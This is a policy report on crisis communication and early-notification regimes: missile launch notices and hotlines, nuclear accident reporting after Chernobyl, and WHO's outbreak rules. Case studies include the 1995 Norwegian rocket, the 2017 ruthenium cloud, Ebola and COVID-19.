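The best-known duty dates from May 1988. At least 24 hours before either side launches a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine, it must tell the other the planned date, launch area and area of impact. The duty covers planned launches, so the two sides exchange notices even when nothing has gone wrong. The recipient can check each notice against its own satellite and radar data, and only has to inform its warning crews. A single missile on an announced path is much less alarming than an unexpected one, although an attacker could still disguise a first shot as a test.

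The American centre's staff director once said it handled more than 7,000 treaty notifications and roughly 15,000 messages a year across all its partners, or about 40 messages a day. New START, a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, accounted for more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023. These figures don't measure how many misunderstandings the centres prevented, but the traffic gave staff constant practice, which the hotline's operators could get only from tests.

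### What still operates after New START

Russia suspended New START in February 2023 but said it would keep announcing launches under the 1988 agreement. That June, the United States stopped sending Russia updates on the location and status of its missiles but kept sending launch notices. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the United States had not responded to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

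The treaty's expiry ended the obligation to send a large share of the messages between the two centres. The hotline and the 1988 launch notices rest on separate agreements, which did not expire with it. *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* (Gamberini, 2024) describes the Washington centre as still exchanging notices round the clock, on subjects including missile launches, chemical weapons and cyber incidents. However, the two governments do not routinely publish their launch notices, so outsiders could easily have missed a lapse in them since February 2026.

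Russia used the channel in November 2024, when it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia had no obligation to announce the launch, because the missile was of intermediate range, but that the Russian centre had sent Washington an automatic notice 30 minutes beforehand. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received brief notice through nuclear risk reduction channels. The channel therefore worked even while the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia. Thirty minutes is far less than 24 hours, but it can be enough to prevent a misreading if someone passes the notice to the people monitoring for missile launches.

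### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists at Andøya in northern Norway launched a four-stage research rocket to study the northern lights. In December 1994, Norway had told Russia and other governments about the flight. It gave a launch window of several weeks rather than a date, because the scientists had to wait for suitable conditions. The notice reached the Russian government, but nobody passed it on to the crews of the early warning radars.

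A radar at Olenegorsk, near Murmansk, picked up the rocket. It was larger than earlier rockets from Andøya, and its speed and separating stages made it look like a Trident missile from an American submarine. A single missile could still have been an attack, because Russian planners had considered that a war might start with one nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, meant to blind their radars.

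The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase connected him to his defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Within minutes, the radar crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, as planned, about 24 minutes after launch.

Of the six links in a warning chain, detection worked, but notification failed inside Russia. Norway's message arrived in good time but did not get from the officials who had it to the crews who needed it. The crews then had to assess the rocket's track without knowing that Norway had announced the launch. They caught the mistake at the verification stage because they kept following the rocket until its path became clear. The 1988 notification duty did not help, since it covers only the long-range missiles of the United States and Russia. Norway sent its notice through ordinary diplomatic channels,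 where no watch officer was responsible for forwarding it.

Specialists disagree about how dangerous the incident was. Some think it was one of the times the world came closest to nuclear war since 1962. Others note that Russia saw no second missile and that its relations with the United States were fairly good. Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, and he had reason to want to look strong during an unpopular war in Chechnya. The sceptics have a good case about January 1995, but the same lapse during a serious crisis would have been much harder to dismiss.

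Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) warns that more states and private organisations now launch missiles and space rockets, any of which another country might mistake for an attack. Members of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement dating from 2002, are expected to announce such launches to one another. More than 140 states have joined, but China has not.

### The shared warning centre that never opened

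The Joint Data Exchange Center would have dealt with another weakness that the Norwegian rocket exposed. In 1995, Russian satellites covered the American missile fields but not the Norwegian Sea, so the radar crews had no independent view of the launch site. American satellites could detect the heat of a launch almost anywhere.

In June 2000, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would work together around the clock, sharing early warning data on launches of missiles and space rockets. A Russian officer puzzled by a radar track could have asked an American at the next desk what the satellites had detected.

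The two militaries had already tried something similar. Over New Year 2000, Russian officers joined Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado in case the "millennium bug", a date fault in older computers, produced false warnings.

The Moscow centre was due to open in 2001. Negotiations stalled over whether Russia could tax the equipment that the United States would bring in, and who would be liable if the Americans caused damage. Meanwhile, the two governments quarrelled over American missile defences. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised in 2009 to revive the plan, but the centre was still not open when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and military cooperation collapsed.

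Tax and liability are probably not the full explanation, because during the same period the two countries settled equally tedious details so that each could inspect the other's missile bases. Those inspections enforced limits that both governments cared about, whereas the centre guarded against a rare mistake. Neither government seems to have wanted the centre enough to compromise on tax and liability.

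The centre's value would also have depended on which country made the launch. If Russia suspected an American attack, its officers would have had to rely on American data, which an attacker would have every reason to withhold or falsify. The centre would have been more useful for a launch by a third country such as Norway, because neither side would have gained anything by deceiving the other and a quick answer could have ended the alarm.

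### Why calls to Beijing go unanswered

The United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998, under which their officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. That April they announced a secure telephone link between their presidents. In 2008 they agreed on a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. It carries voice, unlike the original Moscow hotline. Callers reportedly have to request a conversation 48 hours in advance, which suits a planned discussion between ministers but is too long for warning about a collision or a missile launch.

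*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes what happened when American officials tried to reach China in a crisis, through these links or by other means.

| Year | Event | American attempt | Chinese response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | The United States accidentally bombs China's embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
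| 2001 | An American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collide | The US ambassador in Beijing calls the foreign ministry | The ministry answers after 12 hours |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seizes an American underwater drone | The Americans ask for its return by radio | The vessel acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | Chinese leaders fear an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley contacts his counterpart | The counterpart takes the call |
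| 2022 | The US House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, visits Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, try to reach their counterparts | Neither gets through |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin uses the Defense Telephone Link | The defence minister refuses the call |

Not all of these were hotline failures. In 2001 the Defense Telephone Link did not yet exist, and the ambassador was calling a ministry in the same city. In 1999 the bombing had killed three Chinese citizens, and Jiang may have had domestic reasons to make Clinton wait. The silence of 2022 and 2023 is more revealing. After Pelosi's visit, China cancelled talks between military commanders, defence policy talks and meetings under the maritime agreement. Most routine contact had therefore stopped before the balloon crisis, and senior military contact resumed only after the two presidents met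 in November 2023.

One explanation is that China's leaders do not want the lines to work too well. Freeman and McFarland report that experts think Beijing regards crisis hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders". American ships and aircraft operate close to China, and the United States has less reason to keep its distance if a call can defuse any accident. Chinese strategists also write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage. If this is the main reason, improving the technology will not help.

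The other explanation is that the officers near the telephone lack the authority to answer it. Freeman and McFarland describe a system designed more to pass orders down than to pass information up, in which a junior official who spoke to a foreign government could be accused of foreign influence. Nobody wants to respond until the top leaders have agreed on a position, which may take days.

The 12-hour wait in 2001 looks like officials waiting for instructions. The Chinese defence ministry explained the 2023 refusal by saying that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue, so someone with authority had evidently decided to refuse. The successful contact in 2020 fits both explanations. China feared an attack and wanted reassurance, and unofficial contacts had already carried its concerns to the Pentagon, which may have given leaders in Beijing time to authorise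 a conversation. Slow authorisation and unwillingness to talk are probably both real obstacles, but the most recent refusal points more towards unwillingness.

Each calls for a different remedy. Freeman and McFarland discuss a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text line on which an official could acknowledge a message without formally replying. That would help a duty officer who lacks authority, much as fixed formats help the staff of the risk reduction centres, but it would not persuade a leader who prefers silence to respond. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* argues that existing agreements mostly set rules for routine military encounters and do not involve the leaders who would manage a serious crisis. It proposes standing working groups in which officials from both countries would learn how the other side interprets a crisis.

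Launch notices may be an easier place to start with China, since they do not make it safer for American forces to operate near its coast. In September 2024, China gave Washington some notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, although no agreement between the two countries required it.

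## Nuclear accidents: the duty to notify after Chernobyl

A government can announce a missile test a day ahead, but it cannot give advance notice of a nuclear accident, and the government that knows most about an accident has reasons to keep quiet. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, no general treaty obliged the Soviet Union to tell its neighbours, and Sweden had to work out what had happened from radioactive dust. Six months later, a convention made it a duty to notify other countries of such accidents.

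### From the explosion to the announcement

The times below come from The Spokesman-Review's *Chernobyl Timeline*, the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), and an hourly log of Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant published by Laka, a Dutch nuclear energy archive.

| Moscow time | Swedish time | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 April, 1:23 a.m. | 25 April, 11:23 p.m. | Reactor 4 at Chernobyl explodes and burns |
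| 27 April | 27 April | Soviet authorities evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat; radiation starts to rise at some Swedish measuring stations |
| 28 April, 9 a.m. | 7 a.m. | A routine check at Forsmark finds radioactive dust on an engineer's shoes |
| About noon | About 10 a.m. | Forsmark's managers alert the Swedish authorities |
| 1 p.m. | 11 a.m. | The managers order non-essential staff to leave |
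| 2:15 p.m. | 12:15 p.m. | Defence researchers hear of the supposed leak and analyse an air sample from Stockholm |
| About 3 p.m. | About 1 p.m. | They report a reactor accident, with several Soviet sites as candidates |
| 9 p.m. | 7 p.m. | Soviet television announces the accident |

The Swedish institute had 25 stations that recorded radiation continuously. They registered the cloud a day before anyone noticed it, but the institute began collecting their data systematically only on 28 April, after the call from Forsmark.

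Moscow had sent no warning, so Forsmark's managers first suspected their own reactors. They sent about 700 people to a decontamination station, prepared to shut down one reactor and told oil-fired power stations to get ready to replace its electricity. Managers at the Studsvik research centre, down the coast, also thought the leak might have come from one of their laboratories.

Within about 45 minutes, the defence researchers were looking for a source outside Sweden. They ran a network of air filters designed to detect nuclear weapons tests. The proportions of different radioactive substances in the Stockholm filter showed that the material came from a reactor. Weather service records traced the air's path back through Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, which ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

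Soviet officials insisted for six hours that nothing had happened, according to Time magazine. The four-sentence statement televised that evening said that an accident had damaged a reactor, but not when it happened or how much radioactive material had escaped. It came almost 68 hours after the explosion and 12 hours after the first alarm at Forsmark. The Soviet leaders could hardly have hidden the evacuation of a city forever, but the Swedish findings probably led them to speak that day.

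The delay left other countries with less warning. Sweden held radioactive iodine in commercial milk well below the limit by keeping dairy cows off contaminated grass, but a Soviet notice on 26 April would have given Sweden about a day to prepare before the cloud arrived.

### A treaty in six months

On 21 May 1986 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the organisation that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and sets safety standards, called for a convention. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states drafted it between 21 July and 15 August. The agency's members adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October.

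Part of the explanation is that the drafters could start from existing guidelines. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), states discussed a binding agreement after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but expected the negotiations to take too long. They settled for voluntary guidelines, which the IAEA issued in 1984 and 1985. After Chernobyl, governments turned much of the guidelines' content into law.

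The rules for joining also helped. The convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, compared with 20 for the explosive-remnants protocol, and a state could consent by signing alone.

The drafters also left open the hardest question, which was whether the duty should cover accidents with nuclear weapons, as many governments wanted. The American expert told the final meeting that, until the previous day, his instructions had been to oppose any reference to weapons, even an implicit one. The chairman, Ambassador van Gorkom of the Netherlands, broke the deadlock that day with a new article under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the duty does not cover. The United States, Britain and China said they would do so for weapons accidents, and the Soviet expert said the article created the conditions for such notification. Sweden accepted the compromise "only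 with the greatest reluctance".

France regretted the convention's narrow scope but claimed an implicit right to withhold information that might endanger national security. The convention would probably have taken much longer if the drafters had insisted on settling such differences.

### What the convention requires

The duty applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border. The release must also be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", according to the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The duty can apply before any harm has occurred. The convention covers any reactor "wherever located", as well as fuel plants, waste sites, transport, medical and industrial sources, and power sources in spacecraft. According to the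 2006 study by the OECD agency and the IAEA, this includes military nuclear facilities. A submarine's reactor would therefore be covered, but its warheads would fall under the voluntary clause.

Italy saw a weakness in the trigger for notification, because the government responsible for the accident would itself judge whether the release might cross a border and whether it mattered on the other side. Italy wanted states to report every significant release, and it refused to join the consensus on the convention's scope. Sweden suggested that neighbouring states could add precise trigger levels in agreements with each other.

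Once the trigger applies, the state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It can notify those countries directly or through the agency, which must pass the notice on. The state must then "promptly" supply what it knows about the cause, the weather, and the amount and composition of the release, along with its measurements and the protective steps it has taken. The convention sets no deadline in hours, unlike the later rules on disease outbreaks. Each member must name a point of contact that can be reached at any time.

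The convention does not let the IAEA or a neighbour inspect the site, and it sets no penalty for failing to report. A state must answer an affected neighbour's questions only "as far as is reasonably practicable". If a dispute is not settled after a year of negotiation, a member can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but states can opt out of both when they join. The incentive to report comes partly from a second convention, adopted at the same session, which lets a state ask others for help after an accident.

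Under one article of the convention, a member that has no nuclear activities but borders a nuclear state that has not joined can ask the IAEA to study a radiation monitoring system. Membership has since grown to 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

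### The incident centre and the severity scale

The IAEA receives notices at its Incident and Emergency Centre, which works around the clock and deals with emergencies whatever their cause, including sabotage. National contact points exchange notices and measurements through a restricted website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). The agency also organises exercises, such as one in May 2005 in which governments practised exchanging information about an imaginary accident at Romania's Cernavoda plant. These exercises give staff some of the routine contact that the American and Russian risk reduction centres get from treaty notices.

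Governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to tell the public how serious an event is. It runs from 1 to 7, and each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Three Mile Island rates 5 and Chernobyl 7. The country where the event happened assigns the rating, but its government may know little in the first days and has reason to prefer a low one.

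The Fukushima accident showed how long it can take to assess an accident's severity. Japan informed the IAEA on 11 March 2011, the day the earthquake and tsunami cut power to the plant. Its regulator provisionally rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March, then raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 only on 12 April. The top rating depends on how much radioactive material has escaped, and the regulator needed weeks to estimate a release that had mostly happened in March. It put the total at about a tenth of Chernobyl's, still well above the threshold for level 7.

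Foreign governments were notified of the 2011 Fukushima accident in time, but they had to make their own assessments, and these differed. On 15 March, France's nuclear regulator rated the accident level 6 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). A day later, the United States advised its citizens to stay 50 miles (80 km) from the plant, while Japan's evacuation zone extended 20 km. INES is better suited to comparing accidents afterwards than to deciding whom to evacuate.

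### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

A laboratory in Milan reported ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, in the air on 2 October 2017, and laboratories in 27 other European countries detected it within days, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019). Its concentration was the highest reported in Europe since Chernobyl, though too low to endanger the public. By 6 October, France's radiation safety institute, IRSN, was suggesting the southern Urals as the source in *Detection of ruthenium-106 in the air* (2017).

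The IAEA's incident centre asked governments for their measurements. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 36 countries replied and that the agency shared the results internally on 13 October. The agency also asked 43 member states in the region about possible sources, and none reported an event that could explain the cloud. In November, Russia's weather service said that a station near Mayak, a nuclear complex in the southern Urals, had recorded 986 times the usual level. *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017) reports that a representative of Rosatom, the state corporation that oversees Mayak, denied any incident the next day.

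In *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019) traced the release using about 1,100 air measurements and 200 measurements of fallout. The stations found almost nothing but ruthenium, whereas a reactor accident would have released many other substances. That pointed to a plant that reprocesses used fuel by separating its components. Air samples taken several times a day at Romanian stations showed the cloud moving west between 29 September and 3 October.

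Some stations also found traces of ruthenium-103. Half of it decays in 39 days, compared with 372 days for ruthenium-106, so the share of ruthenium-103 falls as the fuel ages. From the ratio, the researchers calculated that the fuel had left its reactor no more than two years earlier. Most plants wait at least four years before they reprocess fuel, but Mayak had a possible reason to hurry, because it had agreed to make an unusually strong radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy. Later, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, matched ruthenium from an air filter in Vienna to used fuel from a Russian-designed civilian reactor.

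The Mayak Production Association said it had not separated ruthenium from used fuel for many years. It also pointed out that stations in Romania and Slovakia, some 3,000 km away, had recorded extremely high concentrations. But the Romanian measurements show a cloud passing through rather than a local source, and four sites within 20 km of Mayak had high fallout in late September. There is strong evidence that the ruthenium came from the southern Urals but only circumstantial evidence that it came from Mayak, though few other plants in the world could have caused such a release.

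Measurements inside the complex might have settled where the release came from. The European regulators' group asked for them but got no positive answer, according to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*. A Russian-led commission with foreign experts met twice in 2018 and reached no joint conclusion on the source. Jean-Luc Lachaume, who presented the French findings there, said that all the foreign members placed the source in the Mayak region and the Russian members disagreed. The commission's chairman accepted the measurements that Masson and colleagues used but rejected their conclusion, so sharing data was not enough to produce a joint assessment.

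Lachaume thought the release would probably rate 4 or 5 on INES, but it has no rating because no state reported it. Even if Mayak was the source, Russia could argue that it had not broken the convention, since the levels abroad were too low to affect anyone's safety. Italy had identified this gap in 1986, in which an accident can be serious at the plant and useful for other operators to learn from without triggering the duty to notify.

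### Inspectors inside Ukraine's plants

The IAEA has stationed experts at Ukraine's nuclear plants since 2022, so it does not depend on one government's account. Russian forces occupy one of them, the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant on the front line. The agency's public updates describe dangers well before any radioactive release.

On 25 November 2026 Zaporizhzhia lost its only remaining external power line, reportedly because of military activity. It was the 28th time since the invasion that the plant had to run its safety equipment on diesel generators, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). The IAEA reported how many generators were running, that the coolant was warming but still within normal limits, and that the diesel would last more than ten days. Because all six reactors are in cold shutdown, such an outage probably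 would not trigger the convention's duty to notify, so neighbouring countries learn more from these updates than they would from the duty alone.

The agency uses the information to arrange repairs. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency brokered and monitored a local ceasefire that let workers reconnect the plant to external power after 18 days. By 27 November it was seeking a ninth such truce. Both armies have repeatedly paused for repairs, perhaps because neither would gain from a meltdown, but the experts' presence has not stopped the fighting around the plants.

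### Why radiation is hard to keep secret

When others can detect a nuclear accident independently, a government has a reason to report it even if its legal duty to do so is weak. If it stays silent, others can publish their own explanation, as Masson and colleagues did.

Pressure from abroad does not always make a government admit an accident. In 1986 the Soviet Union gave up its denials within a day, when people across Europe needed to know what was falling on their fields. The 2017 cloud was harmless outside Russia, so foreign governments had less reason to press, and Russia kept denying responsibility. Two cases are also too few to show how often governments have reported an accident because they expected to be caught.

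Radioactive releases can be detected abroad because wind carries the material across borders and instruments can measure tiny amounts of it. The Milan laboratory's detectors can pick up concentrations more than a million times lower than the 2017 peak. Investigators can tell the kind of source, and sometimes its age, from the mixture of substances. They can then narrow down the location using weather records and a short list of nuclear sites. Many countries keep their own samples, so no government can suppress them all.

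Software may offer none of these advantages. If someone steals an AI model or trains a dangerous one in secret, no fallout crosses the border. A thief can copy the model and leave the original intact, and the developer holds the logs that would show the theft. A cyber attack does leave traces on its victims' computers, but attackers can route it through other countries and reuse other people's code, which makes those traces much easier to fake than a ratio of isotopes. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre but not what runs inside it. Testing by outsiders is probably the closest equivalent to monitoring the air for fallout, and for most models it can begin only after the developer gives them access.

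## Disease outbreaks: the 24-hour rule of the International Health Regulations

Governments usually cannot detect an outbreak abroad until an infected traveller arrives, whereas a foreign laboratory can detect a reactor accident from dust in the air. For earlier warning, they depend on a doctor in the country where people first fall ill ordering the right test, and on that country reporting the outbreak. In November 2002 people in Guangdong, in southern China, began to catch a new kind of pneumonia, later named SARS. The rules then in force required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003, and the disease reached more than two dozen countries.

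In 2005 WHO's members rewrote the International Health Regulations to cover any event that could spread disease across borders. The new version took effect in 2007 and had 197 parties by the end of 2025. WHO regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, so they do not have to wait for ratification as a new weapons protocol would.

### From a local clinic to a global alarm

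Each country names a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. A clinic that sees an unexpected number of sick or dead people reports to the authorities above it, and the national government must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours.

For the assessment, officials use a decision chart in the Regulations' second annex. They must always notify WHO of a case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For other events, including illnesses that nobody can identify, they answer four questions:

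- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If any two answers are "yes", the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The notice can therefore arrive up to 72 hours after an urgent report reaches the capital, and the time before that report does not count. European cyber law, by contrast, starts its 24-hour clock when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. If officials know too little to answer the questions, they should still keep WHO informed.

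Without waiting for a notice, WHO can use news reports, messages from doctors or information from other governments, and ask the country concerned to verify them. The country must reply within 24 hours with whatever it knows. If the country turns down WHO's help and the danger is serious enough, WHO should tell other states what it has learned.

WHO generally cannot share the information in a country's notification with all other governments until it has declared an emergency, confirmed that the disease has spread internationally, or found that local control is likely to fail. This confidentiality reduces the harm a country risks by reporting early, but it can also delay the warning to neighbouring countries.

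The highest level of alert in the 2005 text was a "public health emergency of international concern". This is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare one, normally after hearing from the affected country and a committee of outside experts, but does not have to follow the committee's advice. In July 2022 nine committee members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, but the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one.

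Declaring an emergency allows WHO to issue temporary recommendations, which are not binding. A government that seriously disrupts travel against WHO's advice has to explain its scientific reasons, but it faces no penalty.

### An invented outbreak

Suppose that a new lung disease appears in a mining town near a border.

| Time | What happens | Duty under the Regulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days 1–12 | Nurses treat a few feverish miners for malaria | None yet, because nobody sees anything unusual |
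| Day 13, 9 a.m. | The hospital tells the health ministry about 11 cases of severe pneumonia and four deaths, two of them nurses | The ministry has 48 hours to assess the report |
| Day 14, noon | Tests rule out influenza and SARS, and the ministry finishes its assessment | The ministry has 24 hours to notify WHO |
| Day 15, noon | The notice is due | WHO offers to help assess the risk |

The deaths make the event serious, and pneumonia that kills nurses and has no known cause is unusual. Those two answers are enough, so the ministry does not need to identify the disease or show that it passes between people. A daily bus across the border would probably add a third "yes".

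An outbreak of salmonella among 200 wedding guests might also be serious, but it would not be unexpected. If the caterer exported no food and the guests all lived nearby, the country would have no duty to notify.

The invented case also shows two weaknesses in the rule. First, if the 11 patients had gone to five hospitals, each might have seen two or three cases and reported nothing. Second, the government concerned decides what counts as unusual or significant. Italy worried about the same discretion in the nuclear convention. The fourth question is especially awkward because officials who expect trade restrictions have an extra legal reason to notify WHO but an economic reason not to.

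### Where the days go

Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, used WHO's public outbreak notices to estimate detection times. Between 1996 and 2009, the median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to 14, and the median time to the first public report fell from 40 days to 19. Much of the improvement came before the new Regulations took effect, so the internet and better laboratories may explain more of it than the Regulations do. The notices also leave out undiscovered outbreaks.

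Bochner and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target*, examined 41 outbreaks and other health threats in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The 7-1-7 target is to detect a threat within seven days, notify the responsible health authority within one day, and complete the first response steps within another seven days. Officials met the notification target in 71% of the events and the detection target in 54%. They met all three targets in 27%. The median notification took less than a day, while the slowest detection took 157 days.

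These notices went to health authorities within each country, and a message to WHO may take longer because it has political consequences. Still, judging by the figures, the 24-hour rule seems to set a deadline for a step that is often already fast. The longest delays come before anyone knows there is something to report.

### Ebola in West Africa and Congo

Ebola probably began spreading in Guinea in December 2013. Doctors there had no experience of the disease, and laboratories identified it only in March 2014. Guinea notified WHO on 23 March, when it knew of 49 cases. WHO's emergency committee first met on 6 August, and the Director-General declared an emergency two days later, after more than 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually caused more than 28,600 cases and 11,325 deaths, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses*.

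Guinea notified WHO as the rule required, at least once it had a diagnosis, but WHO took another 138 days to declare an international emergency. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press in 2015 showed that senior WHO officials had already discussed declaring one in June. They worried that it would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies.

WHO was even slower with the next large Ebola epidemic, in eastern Congo. The committee advised against declaring an emergency three times before recommending it in July 2019. The third time, the acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said there was little to gain and potentially a lot to lose from a declaration. Times in the table run from the first official notice or announcement to the declaration.

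| Outbreak | First official report | Emergency declared | Days between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 |

The figures depend on more than WHO's speed, because an outbreak may become dangerous only gradually. In August 2018, for example, responders in Congo had a promising vaccine and hoped to contain the disease.

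### COVID-19 and the divided committee

On 31 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan, in central China, published a notice about 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. WHO's office in China found the notice online. The next day WHO asked the Chinese government to verify it, and the government replied on 3 January, past the 24-hour deadline. The same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease.

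Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January, when China had 557 confirmed cases, and split almost evenly. Several members thought it too early to declare an emergency, "given its restrictive and binary nature". The committee met again on 30 January and recommended declaring an emergency, which Tedros did that day. China then had 7,711 confirmed cases, about 14 times as many as at the first meeting, although some of the rise came from wider testing.

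The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of the pandemic at the request of WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that Tedros could have declared the emergency on 22 January, eight days before he did. It blamed governments more for what followed because many waited to see how the virus would spread, and it called February 2020 a lost month. An earlier declaration would have helped only if those governments had acted on it.

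The panel also found that the Regulations held back rapid action. It wanted WHO to have the power to publish information about an outbreak without the country's approval and to send investigators at short notice with guaranteed access.

### The penalty for an honest report

South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus to WHO on 24 November 2021. Britain announced a ban on flights from southern Africa the next day, and dozens of countries soon imposed similar restrictions. Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples that had been collected in the Netherlands before the bans began. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in sequencing viruses.

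An expert panel that reviewed the West African Ebola epidemic for WHO in 2015 found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that went beyond WHO's advice.

A government may have good reasons to close its border after another country reports an outbreak. It answers to its own voters, and delaying an airborne virus may give hospitals time to prepare. But the reporting country bears most of the cost, and other governments may become less willing to report the next outbreak. The Regulations have no fund to compensate the reporting country for lost trade and no court that can quickly lift an unjustified ban.

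How much these penalties discourage reporting is less certain. In the study of meningitis in Africa, the offer of subsidised vaccine had a clearer effect on reporting than the threat of restrictions on pilgrims. South Africa reported Omicron promptly even though it could probably foresee the bans that followed. But the governments that most fear bans may not report their outbreaks at all, and those outbreaks would be missing from the records.

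### An alarm with only two settings

Under the 2005 text, WHO could either declare an emergency or not. A declaration was meant to bring help and coordination, but governments often took it as a reason to close their borders. Committee members who wanted the help but feared the border closures had reason to wait for stronger evidence. Waiting reduces false alarms but, like the stricter test in the earlier arithmetic, it also delays the alarm for some real dangers or misses them.

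In *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic*, Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025) analysed 101 emergency committee statements and called for a standard interpretation of the criteria. A standard interpretation might make decisions more consistent, but it would not remove the reason to hesitate.

The 2015 review panel and the January 2020 committee both suggested an intermediate level of alert, which would let WHO tell governments to prepare their laboratories and hospitals without declaring a full emergency. The main objection is that governments might respond to the lower alert with the same travel bans they impose in a full emergency. A nervous committee might also choose the lower alert when the evidence already justified declaring a full emergency.

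WHO already uses a graded scale in its risk assessments, which rate the danger separately for the country, the region and the world. These ratings trigger no duties or formal recommendations under the Regulations, so they are easier to publish but also easier to ignore.

### What changed in September 2025

The United States proposed broad amendments in January 2022, and other countries eventually submitted more than 300 proposals. WHO's members adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024, and these amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. The process took about three years and eight months, even though most countries did not need to ratify the amendments.

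The amendments add a level called a "pandemic emergency". WHO defines it as an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. The disease must:

- have spread widely to and within several countries, or be at high risk of doing so;
- exceed the capacity of their health systems, or be at high risk of doing so;
- cause substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so;
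- require rapid, fair and stronger international action involving whole governments and societies.

The new pandemic level is above the existing emergency level, whereas the January 2020 committee had wanted one below it. Members rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" for events less serious than an emergency. The pandemic level could still help indirectly, because a Director-General can now declare an emergency and add that it is not a pandemic one, which may make the declaration seem less drastic.

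The amendments make only modest changes to the penalty a country faces for reporting an outbreak. A country harmed by travel restrictions can ask for talks with the government that imposed them, and the Director-General can help arrange the talks. WHO must also work to remove barriers to vaccines, tests and medicines during an emergency, and a new mechanism is meant to coordinate money for surveillance and response. These measures could become rewards for reporting, but the amendments did not create a new fund.

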